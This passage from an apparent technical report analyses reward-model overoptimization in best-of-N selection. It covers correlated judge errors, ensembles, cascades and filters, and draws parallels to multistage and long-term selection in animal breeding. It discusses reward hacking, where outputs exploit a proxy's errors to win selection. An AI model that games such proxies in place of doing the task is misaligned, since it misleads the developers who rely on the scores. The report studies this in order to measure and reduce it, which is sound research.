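where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the scores of correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. The estimate is rough, especially at small N, but it shows how sensitive the result is. Suppose the averages differ by 1 and the scores of correct answers have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, the crossover comes at about N = 7. At 1.3 it comes at about 260, and at 1.2 at about 270,000. (These values are original here.) Two reward models with similar pairwise accuracy could thus appear completely different in an experiment that stops at N = 1,000.

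On about 11% of the problems, wrong answers scored higher on average than correct ones. If the scores are normally distributed, selecting the highest-scoring answer on those problems lowers accuracy from the second sample onward, even when average accuracy over all problems is rising.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generation, found almost no overoptimization within the range of N it tested. A model that reads both images and text picked the best of N images for each of 398 prompts. Average accuracy was still rising at N = 32. On the hard prompts, it rose until about N = 120 and then stayed flat. Accuracy fell only on prompts that asked for new objects, by 0.6 points between N = 20 and N = 32. It could still fall on the other prompts at larger N.

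These mixed results are to be expected, because selecting on an imperfect proxy doesn't have to lower the true score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. Every proxy score is wrong, but the ranking is perfect, so selecting harder never lowers the true score. Whether the true score falls depends on whether the proxy's error favors the outputs that selection picks.

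In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) list four possible curves: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and steady decline. In their abstract, they call the rise and fall "inevitable" for methods such as best-of-N, but their theorem allows all four curves.

The theorem also states that the target can change direction at most once as N grows, which is true only if the rank curve changes direction at most once. In a counterexample constructed for this report, the rank curve steps up by one unit at the 30th percentile, down by one at the 90th and up by one at the 99.9th. The target then rises, falls and rises again as N increases. A developer who sees accuracy decline therefore can't be sure it will keep declining, although none of the studies here reports a second rise.

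### Why does the target fall?

Researchers have proposed that the fall comes from heavy-tailed or uneven error, from outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on, or from too few training comparisons. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same curve, because some describe the errors and others describe their causes.

Heavy-tailed error unrelated to the target can't explain the programming failures. As the previous section showed, such error can cancel the benefit of selection but can't make the average result worse than a random draw. Nemotron, Starling and InternLM2-7B all did clearly worse than a random draw. Eurus probably did too, because a reward model that orders 53.7% of pairs correctly can gain at most about 2 points from best-of-2, and Eurus then lost 5.9 points. (This inference is original to this report.) In these cases the errors must have been related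 to correctness. Gao and colleagues' falling curves are weaker evidence, because unrelated heavy-tailed error could also produce a rise and a partial fall.

Uneven error has better support, because Yano and colleagues directly measured the wider spread of scores among wrong answers. But it doesn't explain why a reward model makes larger errors on wrong answers than on right ones.

Gao and colleagues attribute overoptimization to selection moving outputs away from the training data. The Tulu-3 result supports this, since an unfamiliar format turned a useful proxy into a harmful one. But that experiment changed the format of every answer, whereas ordinary best-of-N changes only how far into the top scores the developer selects. The original model writes every candidate, and Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on that same model's outputs. The winners at large N are rare, but they aren't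 foreign to the training data the way a new format is.

The 90,000 training comparisons contained at most 180,000 outputs. By this report's own rough calculation, only about 180 of those would be among the top 1 in 1,000 for their prompts, and about three among the top 1 in 60,000. At N = 60,000, best-of-N is therefore selecting outputs of a kind that almost never appeared in the training comparisons. So for best-of-N, "unlike the training data" and "too few comparisons" are nearly the same explanation.

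Experiments with more data support the view that a shortage of data contributes to overoptimization. The peaks in Aouad and colleagues' curves rose with the number of comparisons, and Gao and colleagues' proxies improved with new comparisons but not with repeated ones. But a shortage of data can't be the whole cause, because Gao and colleagues' larger proxies had a smaller β after training on the same 90,000 comparisons. They also found weak evidence that proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons are about equally robust to overoptimization, whether they reached that error through size or through data.

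A shortage of comparisons doesn't by itself make the target fall, either. In part of their proof, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy that gives each answer its expected gold score given the comparisons. If the comparisons provide no information about an answer, this proxy gives it an average score, so the lack of data leads to a plateau. A trained reward model instead scores an unfamiliar answer by whatever features it has learned, and the score can be very high. The target therefore probably falls when scarce data leaves errors uncorrected among rare outputs and the largest of those errors give bad outputs high scores.

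It remains unclear how often a generally good reward model fails only at the very top. In the 65 combinations from PPE, low pairwise accuracy identified the cases where limiting N would help almost as well as a measure based on the top four answers (0.97 versus 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The reward models with bad top scores were mostly bad at ranking in general. But pools of 32 can't show what happens in the top 1 in 500, and in Yu, Wu and Block's experiment, accuracy had dropped well below its peak by N = 512.

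Researchers could test the role of scarce data by training two reward models on the same number of comparisons, one on random pairs of outputs and the other partly on pairs drawn from the highest-scoring outputs for each prompt. If the target falls because there are too few comparisons between top outputs, it should keep rising to a much larger N when the second model selects the outputs, even if both models rank ordinary pairs equally well.

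## What do further stages of filtering add?

Multistage selection means choosing in several passes, each applied only to the survivors of the pass before. Plant breeders developing a new variety grow many lines, keep the promising ones, and test those again the next year. The statistician William Cochran set out the theory in 1951. Developers of language models also filter in stages, usually because their best test costs too much to run on every output.

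A second stage does more than a stricter first stage only if it brings information that the first score lacks.

### The same score twice

An ordinary reward model gives a text the same score every time, so filtering twice with the same model is equivalent to filtering once with a stricter cutoff. For example, keeping the top 10% twice leaves the top 1%. In a large pool, the selection intensity for the top 1% is 2.67, slightly more than the 2.51 of best-of-100. If the proxy-target correlation r is 0.5, the one-stage formula gives a target gain of 1.33 standard deviations. If the rank curve turns down near the top, two mild passes harm the target as much as the equivalent strict pass.

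After the first pass, the score also looks much less informative than it did before. Under joint normality, its correlation with the target among the survivors is

r' = r · √((1 − k)/(1 − k·r²)), with k = i(i − x)

Here x is the cutoff, in standard deviations above the average score, and i is the selection intensity at that cutoff. Selection removes a fraction k of both the proxy's variance and its covariance with the target, and a fraction k·r² of the target's variance. For the top 10%, x is 1.28, i is 1.755 and k is 0.83, so a correlation of 0.5 among all outputs falls to 0.23 among the selected outputs.

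Filtering outputs by a reward model's score leaves outputs with similar scores, which lowers the correlation between the score and the target. A developer who tested the reward model only on those outputs might wrongly conclude that it doesn't work on good outputs. This kind of selection doesn't change the slope of the target against the score, so an extra point of score still brings the same average improvement in the target. The developer should therefore use the slope to find out whether the rank curve really flattens near the top.

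The survivors have only 17% of the original variance in the proxy but 79% of the original variance in the target, so most of the variation in quality is still available for selection with a different score.

### A second score

Suppose a second reward model also has a correlation of 0.5 with the target, and its errors are independent of the first model's. Among the survivors of the first pass, its correlation with the target is 0.46, twice that of the first score. The table compares several ways to reach the same final 1%. All the two-stage methods keep 10% at each stage. (These calculations are original to this report.)

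| How the final 1% is chosen | Second scorings per 100 outputs | Target gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same fixed score twice | 0 | 1.33 |
| Noisy judge, run again on the survivors | 10 | 1.47 |
| Different score on the survivors | 10 | 1.59 |
| Survivors ranked on both scores combined | 10 | 1.67 |
| All outputs ranked on both scores combined | 100 | 1.69 |

The noisy judge from the earlier worked example has error that is one-third persistent bias and two-thirds measurement noise. Running it again gives new noise but the same bias, so the gain falls between those for a fixed score and a different score. Plant breeders can gain more by repeating a test. *Note on Repeated Selection in the Normal Case* (Robson, 1964) models annual screening in which measurement errors are independent from year to year. In that model, a second season is as useful as a second independent score.

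The figure of 1.59 comes from a common approximation, which treats the survivors of the first stage as normally distributed. *Optimum truncation points for independent culling level selection* (Ducrocq and Colleau, 1989) uses an exact formula for the average of candidates that pass several cutoffs, and it also gives 1.59 here. The approximation is less accurate when the second score closely resembles the first. When the same score is used twice, the approximation gives 1.24 instead of 1.33.

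The fourth row offers the best tradeoff between gain and effort. Discarding the first score after the first stage wastes information, because a survivor that barely passed is probably worse than one that passed easily. Ranking the survivors on both scores achieves 99% of the gain from scoring everything twice. If generating an output and scoring it once takes 1 unit of effort, and the second score takes 10, then scoring 100 outputs both ways takes 1,100 units, while scoring only the top ten a second time takes 200.

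### Index, culling levels and tandem selection

In these examples, both scores measure the same target. Breeders more often want to improve several traits, such as fleece weight and fleece quality, and have three standard ways to do it. *Index selection* combines the traits into one weighted score. *Independent culling levels* set a separate cutoff for each trait and keep only the animals that pass them all. *Tandem selection* improves one trait for some generations, then moves on to another.

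Hazel and Lush compared the three methods in 1942 for unrelated traits of equal importance. The index gave the largest gain and tandem selection the smallest. With n such traits, the index gives √n times as much gain per generation as tandem selection, which is 41% more for two traits and 73% more for three. *A further examination of the relative efficiency of three methods of selection* (Young, 1961) extended the comparison to correlated and unequal traits.

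The index's advantage over culling levels is smaller. The table gives Young's results for two unrelated traits. A trait's importance is its economic weight multiplied by its heritability and its standard deviation.

| Animals kept | Equal importance | One trait twice as important | One trait three times as important |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 9% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| 5% | 9% | 7% | 5% |

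Culling levels gain less than an index because they reject an animal that narrowly fails on one trait even if it is outstanding on the other. The difference is greatest when the traits are negatively correlated. If two equally important traits have a correlation of −0.5 and the breeder keeps half of the animals, the index gains 43% more than culling levels.

For a single choice among model outputs, the closest equivalent of tandem selection is ranking on one quality and ignoring the rest. A developer who cares equally about accuracy and clarity would lose much of the possible gain by ranking on only one of them. If accuracy were three times as important, in Young's sense, ignoring clarity would lose only about 5% of the gain, and a second scoring program might not be worth building.

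Ducrocq and Colleau give two reasons why breeders still use culling levels. First, records may arrive at different times or cost too much to collect for every animal. Second, breeders may consider some animals unacceptable whatever their other merits, in which case a weighted sum doesn't describe what they want. Both reasons apply to model outputs. For example, a program that crashes is useless however readable it is, so a cutoff can represent the target better than a weighted sum.

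An index can also include a measurement that has no value in itself. Young describes using a second trait to correct the first for environmental effects. If the traits' measured values have correlation ρ but the traits have no genetic covariance, the correction multiplies the gain by 1/√(1 − ρ²).

The same algebra applies to a reward model that overrates length, though this application is original to this report. Suppose that, among answers to one prompt, length has a correlation of 0.6 with the reward score but none with quality. Subtracting the part of the score that length predicts raises r from 0.5 to 0.625, almost as much as adding a second, independent reward model. In practice, longer answers are sometimes better, so choosing the right weight requires estimating how length relates to both quality and the score.

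### Dividing the effort between stages

With fixed cutoffs, the same candidates survive whatever the order of the stages, because every survivor has to pass them all. The order does affect the total work, so the test that takes the least work per candidate should normally come first. The remaining choice is how strict to make each stage.

In the example with two independent scores, the best plan is to keep about 6.7% on the first score and then about 15% of the survivors on the second. That gives a gain of 1.60, but the exact split matters little:

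| Kept at the first stage | Kept at the second stage | Target gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 1.45 |
| 20% | 5% | 1.56 |
| 10% | 10% | 1.59 |
| 5% | 20% | 1.60 |
| 2% | 50% | 1.53 |

A developer could therefore cut the number of second scorings from 20 per 100 outputs to 5 and gain slightly more. If the second stage uses both scores, a looser first stage always helps, though by less and less, and the only reason to make it strict is cost. (These calculations are also original.)

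The best division of selection between two traits becomes very uneven when one is more valuable than the other. When the traits are unrelated and the breeder keeps 10% of animals in the end, Young's tables give cutoffs that keep 32% on each trait if the two are equally important. If one is twice as important, the best cutoffs keep 14% on that trait and 71% on the other. At three to one, they keep 11% and 91%, so the cutoff on the less important trait has little effect.

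Until the 1980s, most calculations of the best cutoffs stopped at two traits. Ducrocq and Colleau extended them to six. In one example with six mildly correlated traits and 0.1% of candidates selected in the end, the best plan kept between 11% and 62% at each stage. They note that the best plan may skip selection on some traits when correlations are higher or the traits differ more in importance. An extra filter can therefore make the result worse if it uses up selection that would have been more effective at another stage.

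A first stage that uses very little computation lets a developer draw more candidates. *HSRM* (2026) describes a small verifier that reads the internal activations a model has already computed while writing a solution, so no model has to process the text again. On school-level math problems, this verifier used about 100,000 times less computation per candidate than one with 7 billion parameters. With the larger generating models, its best-of-N accuracy matched the bigger verifier's.

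### When scorers make the same mistakes

It is optimistic to assume that the errors are independent. Reward models often learn from similar text and similar human comparisons, so a second model may overrate the same answers as the first. If it does, averaging the two scores doesn't remove the shared errors, and the second stage passes answers that the first should have rejected.

If J scorers are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, their average has the same error variance as the average of

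J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent scorers. The statistician Leslie Kish used this formula for surveys, where people from the same household or village tend to give similar answers. As J grows, the number approaches 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, endlessly many scorers are worth only two independent ones.

The next table starts with scorers that each have an r of 0.5, and gives the correlation between their average score and the target.

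| Number of scorers | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.63 |

Averaging different judges removes the part of their persistent bias that they don't share, which repeated scoring by one judge can't do. The shared part remains and limits the gain. For the final 1%, an unlimited panel of judges whose errors are correlated at 0.5 gains 1.69, no more than the two independent scores in the earlier example.

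The best weight for a less accurate scorer is sometimes zero. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives the weights that minimize the error of a combined score. In the two-scorer case, derived here from that general formula, the second scorer's weight falls to zero when its error is 1/ρ times as large as the first's, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. At ρ = 0.5, a scorer whose errors are typically twice as large adds nothing, even though its scores would be informative on their own. Weighting the two equally would be less accurate than using the better scorer alone.

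### How independent are real judges?

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The correct label was the majority opinion of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. By the same formula, adding more judges like these could not raise that number above about 2.6.

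All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the items. Nine independent judges with the same accuracy would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

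Kohli's judges labeled separate items, whereas best-of-N compares outputs to the same prompt. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) comes closer to best-of-N, because its judges chose the better of two responses to each prompt. Its main panel had ten judges, made by giving each of five small open models two styles of instructions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

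Stronger judges made fewer errors but shared more of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Using frontier models from different companies didn't help, since they shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did. The difficulty of the questions doesn't seem to explain the correlation between frontier models, which barely changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult the small models found each pair.

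The errors of frontier and small models were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six frontier models doubled its effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised its majority-vote accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three strongest judges alone reached 93.3%. A panel's effective size measures how independent its errors are, not how large they are.

Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective size doesn't predict a majority vote's accuracy. It is an even less direct guide to the outcome of best-of-N, which depends on errors among the highest-scoring outputs. Two scorers could have nearly unrelated errors on ordinary answers and still be vulnerable to all the same exploits.

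### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a set of models whose scores a developer combines. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues trained several reward models and tried cautious ways of combining their scores. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two of these methods. One used the lowest score any model gave an output, and the other penalized outputs for variance among the models' scores.

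The same year, Eisenstein and colleagues reported in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduced reward hacking, the exploitation of a proxy's errors, but didn't eliminate it. According to Afrin and Shihab's summary, ensembles worked better when their members differed before reward-model training than when they differed only in that training. Some kinds of failure still got high scores from every member.

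Both cautious rules depend on disagreement among judges, which can't reveal an error they all share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by showing that different situations can produce identical scores. For example, if every judge adds one point for a long answer, the scores are the same as unbiased judges would give if long answers really were one point better. No analysis of the scores alone can distinguish these cases, so a developer needs outside evidence about the target, such as correct answers or careful human checks.

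Afrin and Shihab also tested ensembles with best-of-N. A very small model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school-level math problems, and five reward models scored them. On the 120 problems reserved for the final test, selecting by the average of all five scores gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time. Using only the reward model that had done best on earlier problems gave 7.5%, and a perfect selector would have reached 36.7%. Taking the lowest score, penalizing disagreement and choosing weights to minimize error all gave results close to the simple average.

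The researchers averaged the results for each panel size over every possible panel, so the comparison didn't depend on which judges were included. Five judges chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than one did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The ensemble reduced the exaggeration in the winner's score much more clearly than it improved the winner. The normal model predicts some difference of this kind, because averaging removes error directly but raises the target only through a higher r.

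This was a hard test for any selector because only 3% of the answers were correct, and 120 problems are too few to distinguish between combining rules that differ by a point or two. In another of their experiments, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The true figure may be higher because the researchers measured errors against another reward model's scores, and any error in those scores looks like an error that all four judges share.

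### Cheap filters before a ranking

The normal model understates what a good filter can do. Suppose that, in the earlier example of exploits, a filter rejects nine in ten exploits and passes every ordinary output. The exploits' share then falls from 1% to about 0.1%, which moves the target's peak from N = 13 to about N = 80. The filter doesn't separate good ordinary outputs from bad ones, so its correlation with the target is close to zero. It helps because it removes outputs that the reward model would wrongly have chosen, so a filter that passed the same exploits would make no difference.

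Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, measured this effect on programming problems. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 128 programs for each problem. The researchers ran each program on a few test cases, discarded any that failed, and ranked the rest with a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model. The table gives the percentage of competition problems solved by best-of-64.

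| How the winner is chosen | No filter | After 1 test | After 10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common program | 2.6% | 15.7% | 17.1% |
| Reward model's top choice | 6.3% | 16.9% | 18.1% |

Running every test and choosing the program that passed the most solved 20.7% of problems. Filtering with ten tests came close to that solve rate and processed about 22 times as many programs per second. It was also nearly three times as fast as the reward model alone, because the tests removed at least 90% of the programs before the reward model scored them.

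Most of the improvement came from the tests. Once programs had passed ten of them, using the reward model instead of picking the most common program added only one percentage point. On HumanEval, a set of easier Python problems, the reward model did slightly worse than picking the most common program that passed, at 90.1% against 92.5%. The tests are an unusually good filter because they belong to the same set that defines a correct program, so they never reject a correct program unless it runs out of time. Filters for essays or advice may reject good ones.

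A filter for syntax errors raised the reward model's result only from 6.3% to 6.6%. The reward model already ranked programs with syntax errors near the bottom, at an average of 97th out of 128, so removing them rarely changed the winner. Programs that failed the tests ranked 65th on average, which Orlanski and colleagues take as a sign that the reward model overrates wrong programs. That average alone is weak evidence, because when a filter removes nearly every program, the average rank of the removed programs must be near the middle. The jump in accuracy from removing programs that failed the tests is much better evidence that many of the reward model's top choices were among them.

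### Which outputs should reach the expensive stage?

A *cascade* is a staged system that uses an expensive model only on some cases, such as those where a cheap model is uncertain. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) tests such a cascade for checking claims against source documents. A cheap verifier handled every claim and passed 29.9% to a frontier model. The cascade cost 61 times as much as the cheap verifier alone.

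Accuracy rose by only 0.8 percentage points, with an interval from −3.4 to 4.9. The cascade approved fewer unsupported claims, 19.2% compared with 23.2%, but the evidence for this was borderline. A modest drop in false approvals may justify using the cascade in a system that checks claims one at a time. The experiment didn't test whether the cascade would choose better among many candidates.

Sending only the uncertain cases to a second check is poorly suited to best-of-N. The dangerous outputs there are bad answers that the first model scores very highly, and it may do so with high confidence, in which case they would be returned without a second check. *CoBa* (2026) instead passes on the highest-ranked candidates, as breeders do. For each question, it generates 16 candidates, ranks them by a small judge's scores and by how often each final answer appears, and sends only the top ones to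 a larger verifier, so an answer that the small judge confidently overrates gets checked again.

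## Why does a proxy's link to the target change over many generations?

A breeder who selects cows for milk yield this year will select again among their daughters and granddaughters. The formula for correlated response uses the variances and genetic correlation of the unselected herd, so it predicts the response to only the first round of selection. It applies to later rounds only if those quantities stay constant, and *Predicting long-term response to selection* describes the evidence that they do as equivocal.

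After one round of selection, score and target are less correlated among the survivors, as in the previous section's filtering example. A developer can restore the correlation by drawing a fresh batch of outputs from the same model, but a breeder can't, because every animal in the next generation descends from the survivors.

### Selection uses up variance

Suppose two genes affect a lamb's weight. A lamb with a poor variant of the first gene is usually selected only if it has a good variant of the second. Among the selected lambs, the effects of the two genes therefore partly cancel, and the lambs differ less in breeding value than the candidates did. Geneticists call this loss of variance the *Bulmer effect*.

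Dekkers, in *Impact of Selection on Genetic Variance*, gives a formula for its size. If the breeder selects equally strongly among males and females, the additive genetic variance in the next generation is

V_next = ½(1 − k·h²)V + ½V₀

V is the current generation's additive variance, and V₀ is its value before selection began. As in the previous section, k = i(i − x) is the fraction of the measured trait's variance that selection removes. The first term comes from differences between parents, which selection has reduced. The second comes from each parent passing a random half of its genes to each offspring, and selecting the parents doesn't affect it.

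In Dekkers' example, V₀ is 100 and the heritability is 0.5. The breeder keeps the best 5% in every generation, so k is 0.86. The variance among the selected parents is 57. Halving that and adding 50 gives a variance of 78 for their offspring.

| Generation | Additive variance | Heritability | Gain over the previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.50 | – |
| 1 | 78 | 0.43 | 14.6 |
| 2 | 74 | 0.43 | 12.1 |
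| 3 | 74 | 0.42 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 73 | 0.42 | 11.5 |

After five generations the average has risen by 61 units. A breeder who multiplied the first generation's gain by five would have expected 73.

Most of this loss happens in the first generation, and it is temporary. If the breeder stops selecting and mates animals at random, the variance recovers to 87 after one generation and 99 after five, because reproduction breaks up the offsetting combinations of genes. Genes that lie close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, which slows the recovery and makes the loss larger. In *Linkage disequilibrium and genetic variability*, Bulmer (1974) considers selection about as strong as keeping the best quarter, which eventually lowers an additive variance of 50 to about 38 if the genes are unlinked, but to about 23 in an animal with as few chromosomes as a fruit fly.

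The Bulmer effect also changes the link to a second trait. Suppose the trait in Dekkers' example has a genetic correlation of 0.5 with another trait that nobody selects on. By the same reasoning, the genetic covariance falls to 73% of its starting value, and the correlation falls to about 0.44. But the selected trait's variance has also fallen to 73%, so each unit of genetic gain in that trait still brings the same gain in the other. Progress in both traits slows down together. The Bulmer effect alone therefore can't turn a helpful correlation into a harmful one. (This extension is original here.)

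However, it can make the later correlated response depend on which trait the breeder selects. If the first trait has a heritability of 0.5 and the second 0.1, keeping the best 5% on the first lowers the covariance by 22% in one generation, while keeping the best 5% on the second lowers it by only 4%. Villanueva and Kennedy (1992), in *Asymmetrical correlated responses to selection under an infinitesimal genetic model*, studied such asymmetries in a model where every trait depends on very many tiny genetic effects.

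### Selection limits

Selection also makes useful variants more common, which changes the variance permanently. A gene with two variants contributes the most variance when each makes up half of the copies in the population. It contributes none once one variant is *fixed*, meaning every animal carries only that variant. Only a new mutation or an outside animal can bring the lost variant back.

In a small population, chance can fix the wrong variant. Hill and Rasbash (1986), in *Models of long term artificial selection in finite population*, use a standard formula for the probability that a helpful variant eventually becomes fixed:

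u = (1 − e^(−2Msq))/(1 − e^(−2Ms))

Here q is the variant's starting frequency, s is its selective advantage, and M is the effective population size, roughly the number of animals that contribute to the next generation. A variant that starts at 10% with an advantage of 0.05 has a 21% chance of becoming fixed if M is 20, and a 63% chance if M is 100. So in the smaller population, the breeder will probably lose the variant despite selecting for it in every generation.

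Alan Robertson worked out in 1960 that if selection on each gene is weak compared with chance, the total response is 2M times the response in the first generation. This rule greatly overestimates the total response when selection is strong enough to fix nearly all the useful variants. In an example from Hill and Rasbash, about 200 genes affect a trait with a heritability of 0.36, and the selection intensity is 1.67. The first generation gains 0.6 standard deviations. With M = 50, Robertson's rule would put the limit at 60 standard deviations, but the response in the model stops at about 8, when the useful variants have run out.

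That is close to what breeders have seen. *Limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse* cites a review of experiments on mice and fruit flies which suggested that the response to selection lasts 20 to 30 generations. By then, lines selected in opposite directions differ by 10 to 20 standard deviations.

Hill and Rasbash note that picking only a few extreme parents raises the short-term response but lowers the long-term one. Where Robertson's rule holds, a breeder who measures 100 animals and keeps the best 10 gains 2.2 times as much in the first generation as one who keeps the best 50. The total response is less than half as large, because so few parents carry forward only some of the useful variants. (This comparison is original here.)

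### Genes that help both traits and genes that trade them off

Selection limits concern the trait that the breeder selects. For a proxy, it matters more which variants run out first. Bohren, Hill and Robertson (1966) studied this with a very small model in *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection*. In the model, some genes affect only trait 1 and others only trait 2. One gene has a variant that raises both traits, which I will call the *shared* variant. Another has a *trade-off* variant that raises trait 1 and lowers trait 2.

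The genes that affect only one trait add nothing to the genetic covariance. The other two pull it in opposite directions:

covariance = 2p(1 − p)·b₁b₂ − 2q(1 − q)·c₁c₂

Here p is the frequency of the shared variant, and b₁ and b₂ are its effects on the two traits. For the trade-off variant, q is the frequency and c₁ and c₂ are the sizes of its effects. When the breeder selects on trait 1, each variant's frequency rises in proportion to its effect on trait 1. The shared variant's frequency rises by i·b₁·p(1 − p)/σ₁ per generation, where σ₁ is the standard deviation of trait 1. The same formula applies to the trade-off variant, with c₁ and q in place of b₁ and p.

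If the shared variant has the larger effect on trait 1, it spreads faster and becomes fixed first. Its positive contribution to the covariance is then gone, while the trade-off variant is still spreading. From then on, raising trait 1 lowers trait 2.

The next table uses one of Bohren and colleagues' settings, in which the shared variant has twice the effect of the trade-off variant on both traits. All variants start at a frequency of 50%, heritabilities are 0.5 and the selection intensity is 1. They report totals after nine generations, and the figures for each generation were calculated for this report from their formulas. Gains are in units of the starting standard deviation.

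| Generation | Shared variant | Trade-off variant | Genetic correlation | Total gain, trait 1 | Total gain, trait 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 70% | 60% | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 88% | 70% | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 98% | 80% | −0.16 | 1.27 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 100% | 88% | −0.38 | 1.44 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 100% | 97% | −0.23 | 1.58 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 100% | over 99% | −0.07 | 1.63 | 0.41 |

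If trait 1 is the proxy and trait 2 the target, this is overoptimization. The proxy rises in every generation, while the target peaks in the third and then falls. Repeating the first generation's forecast nine times would have given a gain of 2.25 in the target.

In this model, the target rises and then falls because its genetic correlation with the proxy changes sign between generations. The breeder never selects harder, and each generation follows the ordinary formula for correlated response. A fixed genetic correlation can't produce this reversal, and neither can a single selection under joint normality.

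### The same population, two different correlations

In other runs, the *realized genetic correlation* depended on which trait Bohren and colleagues selected. A breeder would infer this correlation from the responses to selection.

In one case, the shared variant affected trait 1 twice as much as trait 2, and the trade-off variant affected trait 2 twice as much as trait 1. At starting frequencies of 50%, the two parts of the covariance canceled, so the first-generation forecast was no correlated response. Selection on trait 1 quickly fixed the shared variant and left the trade-off variant, and the realized correlation over nine generations was about −0.25. Selection on trait 2 removed the trade-off variant first, because it lowered trait 2 so much. The shared variant remained, and the realized correlation was about +0.25.

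In another case, the two variants had equal effects and both started at a frequency of 20%. Selecting on trait 1 spread them at the same rate, so their contributions to the covariance kept canceling, and trait 2 didn't change in nine generations. Selecting on trait 2 instead made the shared variant more common and the trade-off variant rarer, so the covariance became positive and trait 1 rose by 0.77 standard deviations.

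The second case also shows that a correlation can strengthen before it weakens. A shared variant contributes most to the covariance at a frequency of 50%, so the contribution of one that starts at 20% grows until the variant reaches 50% and shrinks after that.

Bohren and colleagues conclude that forecasts of correlated response become inaccurate sooner than forecasts of direct response. A trait's variance is a sum of positive contributions, while the covariance between two traits is often a small difference between positive and negative ones. If shared variants contribute +10 and trade-offs −8, a 20% fall in the shared contribution reduces the covariance from +2 to zero. A breeder who knows only the total covariance, and not the separate contributions, can't predict this change and has to estimate the covariance again in every generation.

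Bohren and colleagues cite an argument by Hazel that even selecting on both traits at once eventually lowers their genetic correlation, because the variants that raise both traits become fixed first. They add that a chicken experiment gave this argument some support.

These changes are unrealistically fast in the model because it has only one gene of each kind. With n genes of each kind and the same heritability, the early difference between selecting on trait 1 and on trait 2 would be between 1/√n and 1/n as large. With 100 genes of each kind, that is between a tenth and a hundredth. The asymmetry would still develop eventually, but it would take longer with more genes.

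Correlations were much more stable in a larger simulation. Parker (1966), in *Genetic Correlation and Response to Selection in Simulated Populations*, gave each trait 48 genes with equal effects and set the genetic correlation by how many genes the traits shared. The correlation stayed near its starting value when half of the offspring became parents, but fell when only a fifth did. With simple additive genes, the correlated response closely matched the theory.

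Parker's results are compatible with those of Bohren and colleagues. If all the shared genes push both traits in the same direction, as Parker's description suggests, no trade-offs remain after the shared variants become fixed. The covariance can then shrink to zero, but selection can't make it negative.

### Mice on two diets

Falconer (1960), in *Selection of mice for growth on high and low planes of nutrition*, tested the forecast in mice, treating growth on a normal diet and growth on a poor diet as two traits. The poor diet was the normal food diluted with 50% ground oat husks, which reduced growth between three and six weeks of age by about 20%.

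Falconer selected one line for fast growth and one for slow growth on the normal diet, and did the same on the poor diet. Each line had twelve mating pairs per generation, and he selected within their first litters. He raised the second litters on the other diet, which showed how far the improvement carried over.

The table gives the rate, in grams per generation, at which the fast and slow lines moved apart. If the theory holds, the two realized correlations for the same period should be equal.

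| Growth measured on | Generations | Selected on the same diet | Selected on the other diet | Realized genetic correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal diet | 0–4 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Poor diet | 0–4 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Normal diet | 4–13 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 1.25 |
| Poor diet | 4–13 | 0.46 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

For four generations the agreement was excellent. After that, selecting for growth on the poor diet still changed growth on the normal diet almost as much as direct selection did, but selecting for growth on the normal diet no longer changed growth on the poor diet. The figure of 1.25 comes from a ratio of measured responses. Since a true correlation cannot exceed 1, it is a sign that the formula no longer describes the population.

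*Nutritional influences on the outcome of selection* later remarked that the results for the fast-growing lines "do not make sense genetically", since one line implied a very low correlation and the other a very high one. The results make more sense if the correlation isn't constant. Bohren and colleagues' model allows two lines from the same population to develop different covariances, although nobody had identified the genes responsible in these mice.

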